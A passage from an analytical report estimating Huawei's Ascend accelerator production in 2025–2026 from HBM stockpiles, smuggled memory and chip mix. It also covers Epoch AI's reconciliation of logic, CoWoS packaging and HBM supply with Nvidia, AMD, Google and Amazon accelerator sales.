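The official figure of 200,000 may have been a reasonable estimate if Kessler's staff counted only what Chinese factories could supply, but that count would have missed three-quarters of the Ascends that Huawei shipped. CSIS reported that SMIC was producing 20,000 wafers per month at 7 nm. Using CSIS's estimates of 16 working dies per wafer and a 75% packaging yield, 200,000 910Cs would need 2,800 wafers per month, or 14% of that production. Kessler didn't explain the method in his answer, so this is only one possible explanation.

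An error in the estimate of one year's output also affects the next year's estimate, because it changes the estimate of how much of the stockpile remains. The figures below keep Epoch AI's 80% assumptions and count half of its 300,000 910Bs as production from late 2024.

| Assumed output in 2025 | 910Cs that the leftover memory could support |
|---|---|
| 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs (SemiAnalysis) | about 240,000 |
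| 300,000 910Cs and 400,000 910Bs (implied by Bloomberg) | about 465,000 |
| 200,000 910Cs (the official limit) | about 765,000 |

A low estimate of 2025 output therefore implies a high potential output for 2026. An analyst who accepted both the official limit and the stockpile figures should have expected Huawei to begin 2026 with memory for more than three-quarters of a million 910Cs. An analyst who treated the 200,000 as Huawei's normal yearly rate would have overlooked this memory.

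Stockpiles also make it hard to predict when a shortage will begin. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of HBM by the end of that year and to use up the TSMC dies within nine months. Epoch AI nevertheless projected that Huawei would build 430,000 910Cs from foreign memory in 2026. Of these, 280,000 come from the stock balance above, and the other 150,000 depend on an estimate of smuggled memory.

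### Smuggled memory

The main evidence for that estimate comes from two companies' accounts. Patel and colleagues identified CoAsia Electronics as the only distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China. They reported that it sold HBM2E to Faraday, a chip design firm that supplied packages Chinese buyers could unsolder the memory from. They suspected that the assembler used weak, low-temperature solder to make removal easy. The export controls applied to HBM sold separately, but a finished package with little computing power was still legal to export.

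The two firms publish their revenue every month, and CoAsia's rose sharply soon after the controls took effect. Epoch AI assigned Huawei 80% of the memory it inferred from the extra revenue. It assumed that Huawei put this memory into 910Cs in 2025 and so saved an equal amount of its stockpile for 2026.

To finish 150,000 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield, Huawei needs 1.5 million memory stacks, or 24 million GB. If that is 80% of what the distributors sold, they sold 30 million GB, for revenue of $450 million at Epoch AI's price of $15 per GB. For the same revenue, Huawei would have enough memory for 225,000 910Cs if the price were $10 per GB, and for about 112,000 if it were $20.

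Besides relying on a doubtful price, the estimate may count some stacks twice. If CoAsia sold memory to Faraday and Faraday resold it, the same stacks raised both firms' revenue, and adding the two increases would double-count them. Some smuggled stacks may also be in the 13 million already. Patel and colleagues described that total in April 2025 as memory acquired before the ban, but their September report says it includes other "methods of shipment". On the other hand, the two firms' revenue doesn't include memory that reached China by other routes.

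The estimate for 2026 depends on the type of memory smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers supplied HBM3 or HBM3E, which the Ascend 950DT needs, and estimates that the 2026 shipments were enough for 80,000 950DTs. SemiAnalysis had described the 2025 shipments as HBM2E. If the 2026 shipments were also HBM2E, the same quantity would be enough for about 60,000 910Cs but no 950DTs.

It is also unclear how long the trade lasted. Patel and colleagues believed the CoAsia and Faraday route had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it and revenues returned to normal, but they thought other sources were possible. Epoch AI advises readers to treat its "highly speculative" estimate as a scenario.

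Estimates of smuggled Nvidia accelerators draw on more evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods. The first used indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legal supply chains, and gave a median of 530,000 H100e through 2025. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by their typical volumes, and gave 700,000. Combining them produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because no one knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI's calculation for HBM uses only the sellers' side, with no count of sellers or buyers inside China to compare it with.

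## The Ascend 950PR: an accelerator built without high-bandwidth memory

Half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably contain no HBM. The 950PR has the same compute dies as the 950DT but slower memory. Huawei can therefore keep making accelerators after its HBM runs out, so HBM supply alone no longer limits its total output.

### Two accelerators from one compute die

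| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak operations per second (trillions) | 780 (16-bit) | 1,000 (8-bit) | 1,000 (8-bit) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB or 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Operations per byte read | 240 | 625 | 250 |

The last row shows arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. A 950PR has to perform 625 operations for each byte it reads from memory to stay fully busy, while a 950DT needs 250.

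Whether a workload reaches that number depends on which of two stages the language model is in as it answers a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight (a number learned in training) for every token, or word fragment, in the prompt. With 8-bit weights and two operations per weight and token, a prompt of 2,000 tokens allows 4,000 operations per byte, far more than either chip needs. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each token, which allows two operations per byte for a single user. A 950PR would have to serve about 310 users at once to stay busy, and a 950DT about 125. Each user also adds a separate cache of earlier text for the chip to read.

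The difference in memory bandwidth matters most for how fast a chip generates a single answer. TrendForce gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that fits into 35 GB in a 4-bit format. Reading 35 GB once per token limits a 950PR to about 46 tokens per second for one user and a 950DT to about 114. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill, and Epoch AI reasons that this lets Huawei save its scarce HBM for chips that do decoding.

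### What kind of memory the 950PR uses

Huawei itself describes the memory in both versions as HBM. It calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, but has not disclosed where or how it makes either, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware repeated the label, calling HiBL "proprietary HBM".

People familiar with the product, however, told Reuters in March that the 950PR used "traditional DDR memory", as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. A purported photograph of the package shows what look like memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. The timing also fits, because the 950PR entered mass production when CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR and hardly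 any HBM.

The specifications also suggest that the 950PR doesn't use HBM. It has half as much bandwidth per gigabyte of capacity as the 910C, which uses an old generation of HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 matches the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s with graphics memory, so that speed doesn't require HBM. But a slow custom memory stack would have similar specifications, and Epoch AI considers it possible that CXMT designed one for Huawei. No published teardown had settled the question by early December 2026.

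The 950PR may also come with more than one type of memory. Reuters' sources gave a price of about 50,000 yuan for the standard card and 70,000 for a premium version with faster HBM. The premium version may have been the 950DT, but Huawei was quoting over 250,000 yuan for that card by September, so its price would have more than tripled in six months. It may instead have been a 950PR with HBM. If 150,000 of the 750,000 950PRs had four HBM stacks each, they would require another 750,000 stacks at an 80% packaging yield. Epoch AI's forecast implies only about 1.2 million Chinese-made stacks for Huawei in the year.

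### The 2026 mix in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI bases its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends on four supplies of memory. The 910C line combines what remained of the 2024 stockpile with memory smuggled in 2025. The H100e figures below use Epoch AI's conversion rule, with 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the 910C.

| Product and memory | Units | H100e per unit | Total H100e | Total bandwidth (TB/s) |
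|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, no HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 1.20 million |
| 910C, stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 | 1.38 million |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 | 0.96 million |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 | 0.32 million |
| All | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 | 3.86 million |

The sum matches Epoch AI's published total of 880,000. Using the 800 trillion operations that TrendForce reports for the 910C raises it only to about 890,000.

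The specification of the 950PR matters more. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which carries a 950PR, delivers 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second and has 112 GB of memory. The chip's full specification is 2,000 trillion operations per second and 128 GB. Huawei may be selling dies with some cores switched off, or running them more slowly to save power. If all 750,000 chips shipped in this form, the total would fall to about 800,000 H100e.

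The choice of number format matters even more. Reuters' sources said the 950PR had slightly more raw computing power than the 910C, yet the table gives it a third less. Both can be right, because Epoch AI rates the 910C on its 16-bit speed, and the H100's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed. When running an 8-bit model, a 910C still performs only 780 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,000 trillion for a 950PR. Measured by 8-bit speed, a 910C counts as 0.39 H100e, and Huawei's total falls to about 710,000.

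### What an HBM count still covers

Accelerators with HBM make up 50% of the units in this forecast, 57% of the computing power and 69% of the memory bandwidth. If the 910C counts as 0.39 H100e, their share of computing power falls to 47%. An analyst who knew Huawei's HBM supply exactly would still have to estimate the rest of its output by other means.

If H is the number of accelerators that the HBM supply allows and s is the share of all units that need no HBM, total output is at most

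N = H ÷ (1 − s)

With H at 750,000, total output is 1.25 million units at a share of 40%, 1.5 million at 50% and almost 1.9 million at 60%. An analyst can therefore use the HBM count to limit total output only with separate evidence of the product mix.

Counting ordinary memory would hardly help to estimate output of the 950PR. At 128 GB each, 750,000 of these accelerators contain 96 million GB. On the yields assumed earlier, one CXMT wafer of HBM gives roughly 380 GB in 24 GB stacks, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives at least three times as much. The accelerators would need at most 7,000 wafers per month, under 3% of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025. CXMT could supply memory for several times as many if its other customers accepted less.

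Logic sets a tighter limit. With 51 working dies per wafer and an 80% packaging yield, 750,000 950PRs need about 3,100 SMIC wafers per month. But the product mix can't be inferred from a logic count either, because the 950PR and 950DT use the same die and Huawei can decide late which memory to put beside it. Suppose CXMT's HBM is enough for only 96,000 950DTs instead of 240,000, as in the slower expansion that fits the late-2026 reports better. If Huawei used the spare dies for 144,000 more 950PRs, it would still make 1.5 million units totaling 880,000 H100e, though total bandwidth would fall by 9%. Huawei's unit sales could therefore be the same despite a large error in the HBM forecast.

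The 950PR's price doesn't clearly show which input limits its output. TrendForce reported that the price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September. An HBM shortage could have raised it indirectly, by sending buyers to the product that was still available, but the shortage of ordinary DRAM or of SMIC's wafers could also have raised it.

### The Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million

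Epoch AI's total matches the Wall Street Journal's report of what Huawei expected to ship, but the 950PR half also comes from press reports. In March, Reuters reported a plan for around 750,000 units, citing two people. If the Journal's sources knew of the same plan, the two totals would agree on that half whether or not it was accurate.

The other 750,000 units come from a model, so the match could in principle test it, but the model's inputs allow a wide range of results. The low total below assumes that Huawei received 70% of the HBM stockpile, that smuggled memory cost $20 per GB and that CXMT expanded slowly. The high total assumes a 90% share, $10 per GB and a full twelve months of CXMT wafers.

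| | Low | Epoch AI | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910Cs from the stockpile | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 910Cs from 2025 smuggling | 112,000 | 150,000 | 225,000 |
| 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 96,000 | 240,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DTs with smuggled HBM | 60,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Total with 750,000 950PRs | 1.17 million | 1.5 million | 1.84 million |

The Journal's figure is some evidence against both ends of this range. It does not independently confirm the middle, because a company's shipping target can be wrong and errors in the four lines can cancel out.

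Other forecasts are compatible with 1.5 million but don't strongly support it. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* predicted 2.12 million high-end accelerators from all Chinese vendors in 2026, with more than half, or at least 1.06 million, from Huawei. Its stated growth of 136% implies a Chinese total of 900,000 for 2025, far below IDC's 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES must be counting fewer kinds of product.

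The plan Gulf News reported, for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, seems to contradict Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million accelerators, which contain 3 million dies. Much of the gap disappears when comparing silicon area, because 950 dies are smaller than the 910C's. If all the dies in the plan were the size of the 910C's, Epoch AI's mix would need about a third more silicon than the plan, which is a plausible revision for a plan made a year earlier.

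### Orders and deployments

Revenue provides a separate check on the unit estimates. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), published at the end of April, reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from orders it had already received, most of them for the 950PR. At the prices from the start of the year and 7 yuan to the dollar, 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.4 billion and 430,000 910Cs another $5.5 billion. The total of $11.9 billion is close to Huawei's figure, and the 950PR makes up slightly over half of it.

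This leaves no revenue for the 950DT, although 320,000 of them at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 would add $6.4 billion. Customers may not have ordered it by April, since Huawei had announced it for the fourth quarter. But other mixes fit the $12 billion equally well, such as a million 950PRs and 270,000 910Cs.

Huawei has published little about deliveries. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the Ascend 910C. If each has 384 accelerators, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs, but many of those would date from 2025. Huawei also said that supernodes with the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use, but did not say how many.

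The best figure for the 950DT comes from a customer's plan. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, intends to install at least 160,000 in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. The data centre was still under construction in September, so many of DeepSeek's chips may arrive in 2027. According to the same article, Huawei's latest price increase for the 950DT was 60%, and limited production capacity kept the company from meeting demand.

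### Whether bandwidth limits useful output

An HBM count still largely measures what matters for decoding, because a chip with slow memory is of limited use there. A service that splits its work between the two versions can only answer as many requests as its decoding chips can handle, and extra 950PRs would sit idle or decode slowly. AI agents that write long answers need a lot of decoding, so HBM could limit how many such agents China can run.

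Even then, the count leaves out the 31% of total bandwidth that the 950PRs provide. Software can also change how much memory a given service needs. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reported that the Chinese developer MiniMax moved the cache of earlier text from HBM to solid-state drives and generated 1,589 tokens per second per 950DT. MiniMax compared this with rival models on Nvidia's GB300. Because the models differ, the result is weak evidence about the chips' relative speed, but it suggests that a fixed amount of HBM can support more users than before. The 950DT still needs its HBM to read the weights.

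Huawei's next generation will also come in two versions, the 960DT, planned for early 2027, and the 960PR, planned for the third quarter. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company intends to use LPDDR again, though a continuing shortage could change that. Huawei has asked prospective 960DT buyers to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). An estimate based on Huawei's own purchases and stocks would not include that memory.

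Huawei is also developing a custom HBM with an interface twice as wide as the current HBM4 standard. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes five layers of silicon that Huawei joins as whole wafers. Technicians therefore can't leave out bad dies before stacking, so die yield compounds as well. If 90% of the dies in each layer work, 59% of stacks contain no bad die, but at the 35% yield assumed for CXMT's HBM3, only one in 190 would. Repair circuits could rescue some of the others, but applying the usual formula to this memory could overestimate its supply many times over.

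## Epoch AI's reconciliation of all three components for American chip designers

Companies in the American supply chain publish far more about their sales than Huawei and its suppliers do. Epoch AI used those disclosures to make the fullest public attempt so far to match all three component counts with known accelerator sales. Its model covers Nvidia, AMD, Google (TPUs) and Amazon (Trainium). For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, it estimates the supply of advanced logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, then subtracts what these four designers used. The difference is the residual, the supply with no identified buyer.

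Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists several purposes for this work, including checking Epoch AI's own sales estimates and judging whether exports of Nvidia's H200 to China take capacity away from American customers. The second purpose arises because US licensing policy requires exporters to show that they don't. As of late November 2026, the data ended with the fourth quarter of 2025.

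### Counting the supply

For logic, Epoch AI derives a wafer count from TSMC's revenue and divides it by 0.9, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. This gives 3.8 million wafers for 2025. Epoch AI uses the same assumed wafer price every quarter, so the estimate will be less accurate when prices change. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise its 3 nm prices by up to 15% in late 2026. Using the old price after that increase would overstate the number of 3 nm wafers by up to 15%.

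Interpolating between the reported year-end capacities gives about 645,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025.

The HBM supply is harder to estimate because not every memory maker reports its HBM revenue separately. Micron, the American memory maker, put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split these totals into quarters, Epoch AI uses

HBM market = one maker's HBM revenue ÷ that maker's market share

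SK Hynix, for example, disclosed that HBM made up about 40% of its DRAM revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024. The market shares come from the research firm Counterpoint. If Counterpoint put SK Hynix's share at 50% when it was 55%, the estimated market would be 10% too large.

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars because companies report it that way. It converts the gigabytes in each accelerator to dollars at an assumed price, so an error in that price changes the estimated use but not the supply. If real prices in 2025 were 10% above the assumed ones, the four designers used 99% of the world's HBM instead of 90%.

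This conversion will become less reliable. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the price of HBM to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per GB. It expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit. At those prices, $10 billion would buy between 230 million and 420 million GB.

### Counting the use

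Epoch AI's estimate of component use starts from accelerator sales. It divides Nvidia's reported AI computing revenue by estimated prices, and does the same for AMD, whose accounts are less detailed. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Broadcom's AI revenue. Amazon disclosed a total for its main accelerator, Trainium2.

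Epoch AI then converts each product into components. For memory, the formula is

HBM used ($) = accelerators × GB per accelerator × price per GB ÷ packaging yield

Nvidia's B300 holds 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At $15 per GB and a 90% packaging yield, making a million B300s takes $4.8 billion of HBM, or 43% of the world's supply in the fourth quarter of 2025.

The next step is to date the use. Epoch AI assumes that packaging and HBM use occur eight weeks before an accelerator ships. Eight weeks is a little under two-thirds of a quarter, so it assigns two-thirds of the HBM and packaging to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of shipment. For logic, with a ten-week lag, 77% goes to the previous quarter. If a designer ships 300,000 accelerators in one quarter and 600,000 in the next, its packaging use in the first quarter is

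⅓ × 300,000 + ⅔ × 600,000 = 500,000

An analyst who ignored the lag would count 300,000.

Sales figures also exclude accelerators that a company has built but not sold. Nvidia reported $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, made up of $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in unfinished products and $8.8 billion in finished ones. Companies record inventory at cost, so Epoch AI divides these sums by its estimate of what the components cost to get the number of accelerators. It assumes 70% of the unfinished accelerators had reached packaging and therefore contained memory. Google and Amazon don't hold this kind of inventory themselves, so Epoch AI projects their next quarter's volumes instead.

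Some accelerators could not be sold as planned. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a slower accelerator that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI converts that into 600,000 to 700,000 H20s and includes their components in Nvidia's total component use. It does the same for an $800 million write-down at AMD.

These adjustments can dominate the estimate for a single quarter. HBM made up about 60% of the four designers' component costs in 2025. On that basis, Nvidia's January inventory contained roughly $9 billion of memory, excluding 700,000 H200s that Epoch AI dates separately. That memory equals about 80% of the HBM supply in the fourth quarter of 2025. Moving a tenth of that memory from the fourth quarter to the third would lower the four designers' share of fourth-quarter HBM from 97% to 89%. Epoch AI warns that its estimate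 for the fourth quarter is sensitive to its inventory assumptions, and it is more confident in its annual totals.

### From uncertain inputs to a range

To combine the uncertainties, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs from their assumed ranges. The 90% range covers the middle 90% of the results.

In some draws, the four designers use more of a component than the world produced, which is impossible. For the whole of 2025, this happens in about 5% of draws for HBM and almost never for CoWoS. If the errors are roughly symmetrical, the 5% means that the designers' share of HBM has a 90% range of about 80% to 100%, so the HBM residual could be anything from zero to a fifth of supply. Impossible draws are much more common for CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025, when estimated use was 99% of supply.

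Describing another version of the estimate, Epoch AI explains that it draws each input independently, so the true range is wider if several inputs are wrong in the same direction, for instance because they come from the same analyst. That version assumed a 16-week lag for logic and that only half of the unfinished accelerators had started packaging. It gave 12% for logic and over 90% for both CoWoS and HBM.

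### Which counts limit the estimate

| 2025 | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| World supply (TSMC only for CoWoS) | 3.8 million | 645,000 | $35 billion |
| Used by Nvidia | 7.4% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| Used by all four designers | 10% | 87% | 90% |
| Most they could have made, relative to the estimate | 10 times | 1.15 times | 1.11 times |

The last row assumes that the designers got the entire supply and kept the same mix of products. Subtracting the wafers used for phones, computers and other products would hardly tighten the logic limit, because a 5% error in estimating them is 4.5% of the supply, or almost half of what the accelerators used.

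CoWoS and HBM have few other uses, so their supply determines the number of accelerators much more closely. The HBM count allows at most 11% more accelerators. It sets no strict lower limit, because buyers can store memory. But the three HBM makers were selling all they could produce by late 2025, and few customers would leave such an expensive component unused for long.

An analyst needs the product mix to convert these component limits into a number of accelerators. A B300 holds as much memory as two H200s or 3.6 H100s. If designers had switched from B300s to H200s, the same HBM would have supplied twice as many accelerators.

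The CoWoS limit is also looser than Epoch AI's supply figure suggests, because that figure covers only TSMC. DIGITIMES expected two other packaging companies, Amkor and ASE, to reach a combined 17,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, about a quarter of TSMC's capacity. It separately forecast that about 8% of high-end accelerators would use such alternatives that year. If the four designers sent 8% of their packaging work elsewhere, they used about 80% of TSMC's capacity instead of 87%.

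The most informative component also changes over time. The four designers took 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 but 84% a year later, while their share of HBM rose from 64% to 97%. An estimate based on packaging alone would therefore have set a tight limit on their output at the start of 2025 and a looser one by the end.

Logic production is becoming more useful for estimating accelerator output. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that AI-related chips would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, as Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved their accelerators to that process. At 86%, the logic count would set about as tight an upper limit on the estimate as the CoWoS count did in 2025. But the 86% includes processors and networking chips, and some accelerators use older processes. The logic-based estimate also depends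 on the mix of accelerators, since Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving 5% of the 3 nm wafers for smartphones to AI in 2026 would be enough for 100,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators or 300,000 of Google's TPU v7s.

### The memory without a known buyer

In the fourth quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, was not bought by any of the four designers. The share fell to 15%, or $940 million, in the next quarter. Epoch AI links the drop to Chinese stockpiling before the American controls. The deadline was 31 December, so the last-minute purchases fell in the fourth quarter.

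The purchases were large enough to account for much of the residual. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that December. At 16 GB per stack and $12 to $15 per GB, those stacks were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or half to two-thirds of the residual. Epoch AI assumed 16 GB because that is what the Ascend 910B uses. If the stacks held 24 GB, they were worth $2.0 to $2.5 billion and would account for nearly all of the residual.

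| | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM supply | $4.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Used by the four designers | $3.1–3.3 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| No known buyer | $1.6–1.8 billion | $2.65 billion | $0.94 billion |
| Share without a known buyer | 32–36% | 36% | 15% |

However, the share of HBM with no known buyer was not unusual in the fourth quarter of 2024, despite the events of December. The four designers took between 64% and 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was about a third even when no deadline was near. It grew by about $1 billion between the third and fourth quarters, but the whole market grew by half, and a constant share would explain most of the increase.

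Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies had been buying for months. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (August 2024) reported that they had increased their purchases since early that year, and that China provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. But Chinese purchases don't account for the whole year's residual. The four designers used about $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024, which leaves roughly $6.3 billion as the residual. The 13 million stacks in the Chinese stockpile, at the same size and prices, were worth $2.5 to $3.1 billion. More than $3 billion remains unexplained, and could reflect other designers, stocks held by intermediaries or errors in the model.

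The fall in early 2025 also has several possible causes. Of the $1.7 billion drop in the residual, $1 billion comes from smaller supply and $0.7 billion from higher use by the four designers. Losing Chinese customers would reduce sales, but so would the temporary gap in demand that Samsung expected, according to TrendForce, while major clients switched to improved HBM3E. Sales outside China were also weak. DIGITIMES reported that South Korea's exports to Taiwan in the category that includes HBM fell by 51% in January 2025 from the month before. Memory shipped to Taiwan typically goes to TSMC for packaging, so this decline had little to do with Chinese stockpiling.

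Timing errors could produce much of the contrast between the two quarters. If $500 million of the HBM use that Epoch AI assigned to the first quarter of 2025 belonged in the fourth quarter of 2024, correcting the error would change the residuals from 36% and 15% to about 29% and 22%. That amount is about a tenth of the designers' use in either quarter.

The H20 write-down shows how a false signal could arise. If HBM made up 55% to 60% of the cost of the unsold H20s, as it did for the designers' accelerators overall, they contained about $1.1 billion of memory. Epoch AI's production dates place roughly half of that in each of the two quarters. If Nvidia had not disclosed the loss, an analyst would have seen an extra $1.1 billion of HBM with no known buyer, although all of it was in warehouses belonging to Nvidia or its suppliers. That amount is not much less than the estimated value of the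 December purchases.

Someone with no information about China could still have suspected secret purchases by a process of elimination. HBM supply in the model is based on sales, so the residual can't be memory that Samsung failed to sell. Few other customers could have used a third of the world's supply. Intel, for instance, missed a target of only $500 million in accelerator sales in 2024. The residual also caps the size of any secret purchases. At $12 to $15 per GB, $2.65 billion buys 11 to 14 million stacks of 16 GB, enough for 1.1 to 1.4 million Ascend 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield.

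That limit is about twice what Samsung is thought to have shipped in December, and the residual doesn't identify China as the buyer. Analysts already knew about the purchases from earlier reports. The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) had reported the estimate of 13 million stacks in April 2025, a year before Epoch AI launched its component data. The residual supports those reports by showing that the American designers' purchases left enough memory unaccounted for. Without the reports, an analyst would have had many possible explanations for the residual and no good way to choose among them.

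### Tests against outside figures

Epoch AI compares its results with estimates from banks and research firms. Most are close.

| | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2025 | 1.28 million | 1.19 million (SemiAnalysis) |
| CoWoS wafers for Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| CoWoS wafers for AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| CoWoS wafers for Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
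| CoWoS wafers for Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, all of Broadcom) |
| Four designers' share of HBM, 2025 | 90% | 95% (TrendForce) |

In individual quarters, Epoch AI's count of 3 nm wafers is between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggests its fixed wafer price may be too low for some quarters. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, because if there were 10% fewer wafers, the four designers would have used 11% of the supply instead of 10%.

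The HBM comparison matters more because the two estimates agree closely on the known buyers but differ by a factor of two on the share left for everyone else. TrendForce and Epoch AI respectively give Nvidia 68% and 69% of the market, AMD 10% and 7%, Google 9% and 8%, and Amazon 8% and 6%. Each difference is at most three percentage points, but together they leave 5% for other buyers in TrendForce's estimate and 10% in Epoch AI's.

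The H20 write-down is a better test of Epoch AI's cost estimates because the dollar amount comes from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI and press reports both put the number of units at 600,000 to 700,000, which implies a cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 each.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 3 million accelerators of its Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, by October 2025. Epoch AI's sales model gives 2.54 million, or 460,000 fewer. At $15 per GB, those 460,000 accelerators would contain $1.3 to $2.0 billion of HBM, depending on the version. Including them would explain up to half of the HBM residual for 2025.

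Some forecasts of Nvidia's wafer use are higher than Epoch AI's estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reported Morgan Stanley's forecast that Nvidia would use 535,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 280,000 wafers for logic and 377,000 for packaging. DIGITIMES expected Nvidia to need 380,000 wafers of CoWoS-L alone, while Epoch AI's 377,000 covers every version of CoWoS. Both forecasts were made early, and Nvidia may have produced less than they assumed.

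### How independent the tests are

Several of the outside figures come from the same sources as the model's inputs. Epoch AI takes much of its CoWoS capacity series from Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a SemiWiki forum post that repeats figures from the newsletter SEMI Vision. The post also puts AMD at 8% of CoWoS demand in 2025 and Broadcom at 13%, and Epoch AI uses these shares to check its own 8.6% for AMD and 13% for Google. These shares were forecasts, published before 2025 had properly begun. SemiMedia's *TSMC to expand monthly CoWoS capacity to 70,000 wafers in 2025* (2025) repeated both sets of figures on 3 January 2025 and attributed them to "industry insights". A reader who saw the newsletter, the forum post and the news article could easily count one estimate three times.

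The HBM test has a similar weakness. TrendForce's October 2025 bulletin described its split of HBM demand among AI chip makers as "Based on Chip Shipments". If TrendForce calculated the 2025 shares the same way, it multiplied the number of accelerators by the memory in each, as Epoch AI did. Close agreement would then show that the two had similar estimates of accelerator sales, but would be weak evidence of how much HBM the memory makers produced.

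SemiAnalysis supplies the wafer counts that Epoch AI checks its estimates against, some of the accelerator prices behind the sales estimates, and the figure for Samsung's December shipments. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it relied on any of the same sources.

The companies' own disclosures are therefore the strongest checks. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2s at about 2.5 million, partly from satellite images of data centres. After Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million, Epoch AI lowered its figure to match.

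Comparing the component counts would not have revealed that error. Amazon's share of the world's HBM in 2025 is 6% with the corrected figure and would have been about 11% with 2.5 million Trainium2s. The higher figure would have raised the four designers' total from 90% to 95%, which is still possible. Even in the best-documented supply chain, a designer as small as Amazon could make nearly twice as many accelerators as analysts believed without pushing total memory use above world production.

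### Why the method doesn't transfer to China

Epoch AI's comparison depends mainly on audited accounts and a small number of suppliers. TSMC's accounts cover most of the advanced logic wafers, and three companies make nearly all the HBM. Nvidia has to report its unsold stock and its losses on products it can't export, and misleading investors about either would be illegal. Epoch AI can therefore estimate supply from the sellers' accounts and, separately, consumption from the buyers' accounts.

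Huawei doesn't publish Ascend sales, so the buyer's own figures are missing. Epoch AI instead uses figures that come mainly from SemiAnalysis, which is also the source of many of the component estimates for China. SMIC and CXMT don't report separate revenue for Ascend wafers or HBM. SJ Semiconductor's accounts are more useful, but they don't list which accelerators it packages.

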